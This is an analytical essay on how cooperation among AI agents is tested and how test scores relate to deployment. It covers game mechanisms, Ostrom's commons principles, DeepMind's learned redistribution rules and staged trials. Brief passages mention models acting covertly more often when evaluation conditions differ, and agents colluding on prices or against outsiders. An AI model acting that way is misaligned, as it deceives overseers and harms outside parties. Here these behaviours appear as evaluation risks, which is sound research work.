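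- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability δ after each round. Suppose they all stop contributing for good once anyone free rides. A free rider then gains 0.5 immediately and loses 0.5 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so free riding doesn't pay if δ is at least 0.5. Tewolde and colleagues used 0.8, which gives four later rounds on average.
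- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can see what their new partners did before. Free riders lose if later partners refuse to cooperate with them. But refusing can look like free riding too, unless the record also shows whom the player was refusing.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. The mediator announces that it will contribute for everyone if all three delegate, and will otherwise keep the units of those who did. If the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 by delegating and 1 by free riding. A player who delegates while others refuse earns the same as by free riding, so delegating carries no risk.
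- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments tied to their actions. If every free rider has to pay 0.3 to each of the other two, free riding saves 0.5 but costs 0.6, so contributing is better whatever the others do.

The other games were a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both charge 2. The "cooperative" outcome is for both to charge 5, so a high score could mean that agents are good at colluding. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could help agents cooperate against outsiders.

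Contracts and mediation raised payoffs the most when all six models were equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without any of the four changes, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02, where 1 is what players earn if all cooperate. With repetition it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it rose to about 1. Competition between models can increase cooperation when the incentives favor it. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, because the reputation results don't come from separate contests between particular models.

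Reputation may have worked poorly because the models gave one another little reason to build a good record. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

A high average can also hide unequal gains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Its average has a wide margin of error (0.29). Still, a company represented by such an agent might prefer a different contract, even if the group did well.

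Each change depends on something that the experiment supplied automatically:

| Change | What others must be able to observe | What somebody must enforce or guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | What each partner did before | That the same parties are likely to meet again |
| Reputation | An accurate record tied to a lasting identity | That free riders can't return under a new name |
| Mediation | The mediator's plan and who has delegated | That the mediator follows its plan and players can't back out |
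| Contracts | Whether each party did what it agreed to do | Payment, in something both parties value |

Drivers on a highway seldom meet again, so repeated interaction is a poor solution for them. Mediation may work better, and Tewolde and colleagues give the example of drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes. Contracts can fail even if a court will enforce them, because some losses are hard to compensate. For example, an owner who is attached to an object may lose more by giving it away than the recipient gains.

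### What lasting commons have in common

Communities have kept some shared fisheries and irrigation systems going for centuries without a designer to set their payoffs. Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of successes and failures and looked for the specific rules that worked. They found none that the successes consistently shared. In 1990 she proposed eight more general principles instead. Most have some counterpart in CoopEval, often because the researchers had already dealt with the problem:

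| Ostrom's principle | In a lasting commons | In CoopEval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | The researchers choose the players |
| Fair division | Those who benefit more bear more of the costs | Agents can write this into a contract |
| Collective choice | Most users can help change the rules | Agents vote on contracts and mediators |
| Monitoring | Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and one another | Software reports past moves correctly |
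| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty | Agents can retaliate or agree on payments |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | The rules leave nothing to dispute |
| Right to organise | The government lets users make their own rules | The researchers allow it |
| Nested organisation | Small groups belong to larger ones | Groups have two or three players |

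Ostrom points out that rules are a public good. Everyone benefits from good rules, including people who didn't help agree on them, so a group can fail to produce any. Monitoring raises the same problem. Agents in CoopEval lose no points by proposing a contract or voting on it, whereas villagers have to spend evenings in meetings and days on patrol. Some communities take turns monitoring, and others pay someone to do it. Ostrom cites a study of 130 forests in a dozen countries, which found that local people were more likely to monitor a forest if they had a recognised right to harvest from it, and that the forests they monitored were in better condition.

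She was surprised that the first fine for breaking a rule was often too low to make cheating unprofitable. She suggests that the offender learns from the fine that others are watching, and everyone else learns that the rules still apply. In the theoretical argument for repetition, by contrast, a single offence ends cooperation permanently. This penalty works in theory because the players never make mistakes. In a real fishery, someone will eventually misread a boundary marker, and a small fine lets the others continue to trust that person.

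Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against 91 later studies, which included 77 cases detailed enough to examine separately. In each case, they checked which principles were present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The evidence was weakest for nested organisation, whose association with success was significant only at the 10 percent level.

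This is better evidence about deployment than any simulated orchard provides, because the resources and the people were real. But it doesn't prove that the principles cause success, because a community that already gets on well may find it easier both to agree on rules and to protect its forest. Many case studies also didn't cover some of the principles, so Cox and colleagues had to test each one on a different subset of cases. The people in these communities also expected to stay, whereas a company can replace its agents quickly.

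### Learning a rule in simulation and trying it on people

Ostrom's communities worked out their rules over many years. Two studies led by Raphael Koster at Google DeepMind tested whether a learning agent could find good rules much faster by practising on simulated people.

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a ten-round public goods game with four players. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three each received either 10 coins or an equal smaller amount. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided the total among the players. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played. They then trained an agent on these simulated players to find a rule that would win as many of their votes as possible. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and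 one of three standard rules, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

The table shows what each standard rule would pay if the richer player contributed 5 of 10 coins and the other three each contributed both their coins. The last column gives the share of real votes for the learned rule in all contests against each standard rule.

| Standard rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives | Votes for the learned rule |
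|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The learned rule resembled the third standard rule, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It had no clear advantage over the third rule when starting amounts were most unequal. But it won 62.4 percent of the vote against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

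The realism of the simulated players affected how well a rule worked with real people. In another experiment, the researchers trained a rule on players that only maximised their own earnings. With unequal starting amounts, this rule paid mostly the three poorer players. Real people in the richer position soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. 57.2 percent of participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people. When everyone started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well.

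Maximising votes again raises the question of whose interests count, because a majority can vote to take from a minority. That didn't happen in Koster and colleagues' experiment, but they acknowledge the danger and suggest adding protections for minorities to the agent's objective.

The later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a harvest game. A manager controlled a pool of 200 units and in each round divided some or all of it among four people, who kept part of what they received and returned the rest. Returned units grew by 40 percent, up to the pool's limit of 200. The players therefore had to return about 71 percent (1 / 1.4) of what the manager gave out to keep the pool from shrinking. If the pool ran out, the game ended.

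The researchers again trained a learning agent on imitations of people, this time to maximise the total amount that players kept. In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four under this manager or one of three fixed rules, with these results:

| How the manager divided the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
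| Half equally, half in proportion to returns | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | 0% |
| Learned rule | 65% | About 36% |

Under the proportional rule, a player who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, and so could never make up for it. The learned manager also cut players off, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Its penalties, like those in Ostrom's communities, allowed players to resume cooperating. Players kept about 150 percent more in total under the learned manager than under the proportional rule, and they shared it more equally.

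The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on what the agent had learned. Player i receives

eᵢ = w(R / 4) + (1 − w)R(cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ), with w = (R / 200)²²

where R is the size of the pool and cᵢ is what the player last returned. With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone receives the same. At 190 units w is already down to 0.32, and at 180 it is 0.10, so the manager gives most to those who returned most until the pool has almost recovered. The simulated players had never encountered this rule, but they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as the learned manager with real people.

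In a larger comparison, a retrained manager produced a higher total than the simple rule but divided it less equally. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Their preference is hard to interpret because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but described only the retrained manager's goal. Still, it shows that people wouldn't always choose the arrangement with the highest total.

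These experiments are good evidence that some results transfer from simulated players to real ones. In a third project, *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, an agent that practised in simulation learned to make recommendations that kept cooperation high among real participants. But in both of Koster's studies, the participants came only from the United Kingdom and the United States, and they played for small payments in the same kind of game that the simulated players had learned from. The manager in the 2025 study also controlled the whole pool, so nobody could take more than it offered. On an open fishing ground, someone would first need the authority to set quotas and a way to stop boats from exceeding them.

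## What evidence would justify a claim about deployment?

The people who played under Koster and colleagues' learned rules played the same game as the simulated players, but a deployed agent will also meet situations that nobody tested. Its performance in those situations can be predicted only roughly from a test score.

### What a test score leaves open

Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 in any situation. A testbed draws situations from one distribution and reports the agent's average score, m. Deployment draws from another distribution, in which a share u of the situations are of kinds the testbed lacks. If the rest match the testbed, the agent's real average is

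(1 − u)m + ux

where x is its average in the untested situations. The test doesn't restrict x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. With m = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the familiar situations contribute 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the untested ones add between 0 and 0.3, so the real average can lie anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86. The width of this range is always u. Repeating the same tests measures m more precisely but doesn't narrow the range.

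The calculation assumes that u is known. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), specifying a distribution of future interactions doesn't show that they will follow it, because users' behavior may depend on the model's replies and the product's design. Other agents may adapt too. If u could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, the range widens to 0.48–0.88.

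The original range also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in familiar situations once it is deployed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation. That work did not concern cooperation, but if a similar effect lowered the agent's average in familiar situations from 0.8 to 0.7 outside the test, the bottom of the range would drop to 0.49.

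Adding an intermediate test doesn't necessarily help. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that each step from a benchmark to a claim about use can have good support while the whole chain does not. Suppose that game scores correlate at 0.5 with teamwork on test projects, and that teamwork correlates at 0.5 with performance in deployment. The correlation between game scores and deployment must then lie within

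0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75

which runs from −0.5 to 1. The games could predict deployment perfectly, or the models that did best in them could tend to do worse. Only measuring the same agents in both would settle it.

### Narrowing the range

The most direct remedy is to test some of the untested situations. Suppose that adding new rules and partners to the testbed covers two thirds of them, and that the agent averages 0.6 in the newly tested ones. Its real average is then at least 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 and at most 0.78, since the tenth of situations still untested can add at most 0.1.

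Publishing results for each scenario also helps, because users can weight them to match their own circumstances. An agent that scores 0.9 among cooperators and 0.5 among free riders averages 0.8 in a testbed where three quarters of the scenarios involve cooperators. For a user who expects the opposite mix, the average is 0.6. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) develops a statistical correction for such differences between test and deployment. But reweighting cannot provide a score for a kind of situation that the test doesn't include.

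*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that without item-level results, nobody can tell what drives a score or justify a claim based on it. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, developers would state which deployment settings their tests represent poorly. This would give users a starting point for estimating u.

Current practice falls well short of these proposals. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid, and few used statistical tests. Researchers often check whether a new benchmark agrees with an older one on the same subject, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that the older one may be invalid too.

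### Predicting scores in new scenarios

If researchers label what each scenario demands, they can try to predict an agent's score in a scenario it has never played. Both the Melting Pot and the Concordia contests used a measurement layout, a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its past scores and compares them with the demands of a new task. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) introduced this method.

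Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used a simple version for Melting Pot. It has seven demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions, and each is either present in a scenario or absent. For scenario i and demand j, let δᵢⱼ be 1 if the demand is present and 0 if not. The expected score is

Λᵢ = Πⱼ [(1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ]

where θⱼ is the agent's ability to meet demand j and ρ is a base rate that applies when a demand is absent. If ρ is 0.95, an agent expects 0.95⁷ = 0.70 in a scenario with none of the demands. If a scenario requires two abilities, which the agent has at levels of 0.6 and 0.9, the expected score is 0.95⁵ × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.42. Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

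The contest's highest-scoring entries had high base rates, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. This fits the other evidence that an entry could win without being a good partner.

How well did the method predict? In an earlier analysis of eight entries, Trivedi and colleagues used labels for the four worlds and four other features, and held back a tenth of the data to test the predictions. That amounts to about five scenarios per entry. On a scale from 0 to 1, the errors were:

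| Prediction based on | Mean squared error | Square root of that error |
|---|---|---|
| The entry's own average | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| Measurement layout | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost, a general machine-learning method | 0.013 | 0.11 |

These figures are averages across the eight entries. The paper's printed averages are slightly lower and don't match its own rows. The layout halved the mean squared error, but nearly half of that reduction came from a single entry. XGBoost did even better, but it was trained on all eight entries at once and doesn't produce a profile of abilities.

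Tešić and colleagues got more data by splitting each scenario's 80 games into 16 blocks of five. They trained on 80 percent of the blocks and tested on the rest, but don't mention keeping each scenario's blocks together. If they split the blocks at random, almost every scenario in the test data would also appear in the training data. The test would then cover new games in known scenarios, which are easier to predict than new scenarios. They also chose the seven demands partly because those demands were associated with lower scores in the contest.

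Even so, the predictions for several entries were poor. Tešić and colleagues interpreted an entry's profile only if the layout explained more than 25 percent of the variance in its scores, which reduces the typical error by just 13 percent. In Concordia, Smith and colleagues required 35 percent, which reduces it by 19 percent. Their layouts predicted about as well as ordinary linear regression and less well than XGBoost. For some agents, all three methods did worse than predicting the agent's average.

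Measurement layouts are more useful for finding an agent's weaknesses than for forecasting its scores. A stricter test would be to predict scores in one world, such as Clean Up, using only data from the other worlds. Tešić and colleagues leave open how well the method would work in other testbeds, let alone in deployment.

### More runs cannot replace more models

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls the degree to which a score predicts real-world performance its predictive criterion validity. To measure this across models, researchers need to test many models. Running one model a thousand more times gives a better estimate of that model's score, but doesn't show whether another model with the same score would also perform well in the real world.

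For n independent models, the smallest correlation that reaches significance at the 5 percent level is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is about 2.02 when n is 41. This gives 2.02 / √(4.08 + 39) = 0.31. The models in the study linking games to scientific reports were not fully independent, however. Kumar and colleagues drew their 41 models from 12 families, and some were the same model run with and without extended reasoning. If only the families counted as independent, the threshold would be 0.58.

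Much larger samples would be necessary to detect a link as weak as the average correlation of 0.14 between people's choices in games and their behaviour elsewhere. The standard formula for the sample size is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, with z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real correlation. For r = 0.14, z is 0.141 and n is about 400. With 41 models, the chance of detecting such a correlation would be only about 14 percent.

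A company that wants to release one agent can test it under conditions progressively closer to its intended use. It doesn't need to know whether games predict deployment behavior for models in general, which is difficult to establish because 400 independent language models are hard to assemble.

### A staged test

The stages below run roughly from cheap to expensive, so that a bad agent fails before it can do much harm.

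| Stage | What changes | Result that should stop or delay release |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Payoffs, wording and scale | The agent contributes as much when contributing helps nobody |
| Mixed groups | Number and type of co-players | Cooperation survives only among copies of the agent |
| Outsiders | Whose gains and losses count | The players gain at other people's expense |
| Live participants | People replace simulated partners | People stop cooperating or get worse outcomes |
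| Limited field trial | The stakes become real | The result falls outside the range predicted in advance |

In the first stage, testers need to vary the technical set-up as well as the incentives. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that small changes in prompts, supporting software or token budgets can reverse a result. Logs of the agent's actions can help testers tell a response to incentives from a misunderstanding of the task.

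A game with five seats and four types of agent allows 56 different groups under one set of rules, and the number grows quickly as seats or types are added. Testers can start with the groups they expect in deployment, then search for the ones in which the agent does worst.

Tests for harm to outsiders can require very many games if the harm is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how many. Suppose an unacceptable agent harms outsiders in 1 game in 100 and an acceptable one in 1 in 200. A run of 458 games without harm is then about ten times as likely with the acceptable agent as with the unacceptable one. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same ratio takes about 4,600 games. Both figures assume that the games are independent and that harm is as frequent in the test as it would be in deployment.

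Kaur's method also shows the value of scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm. If an unacceptable agent gives in 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent, two harmless trials are 81 times as likely with the acceptable agent. But if both kinds give in equally often, the trials can't distinguish them. Testers could check a scenario by first running it on agents they have deliberately made selfish or considerate.

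Simulated partners can't show how people will respond to an agent. *Reality Check* (2025) calls this arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks, because a fixed test leaves out how people interpret an AI system's output and act on it. In trials with people, testers can randomly assign participants to groups with and without the agent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but don't answer the real question. For cooperation, the state of the shared resource and each person's gains are better outcomes to measure than the number of deals, how polite the agent sounds or how satisfied people say they are.

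Before the field trial, the company should publish a prediction, the main outcome it will measure and the conditions for stopping early. The prediction has to be narrow enough that the results could contradict it. A real average of 0.60, for example, would contradict the narrower range of 0.68 to 0.78 but not the original one of 0.56 to 0.86. The company should name the outcome in advance because checking 18 unrelated outcomes would give it a 60 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect by luck. Kaur notes that medicine adopted large, pre-registered trials after failures such as thalidomide, which regulators had first approved as safe because small trials showed no harm.

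If agents in the same market or on the same road affect one another, the company has to randomise whole areas rather than individual users. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 80 percent power takes about 63 areas with the agent and 63 without, since 2 × (2.8 / 0.5)² is about 63. The share of users who have the agent should also vary between areas. Margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after all the competing stations in an area had adopted pricing software, so a three-month trial that gave the software to one station in each town would have missed the rise.
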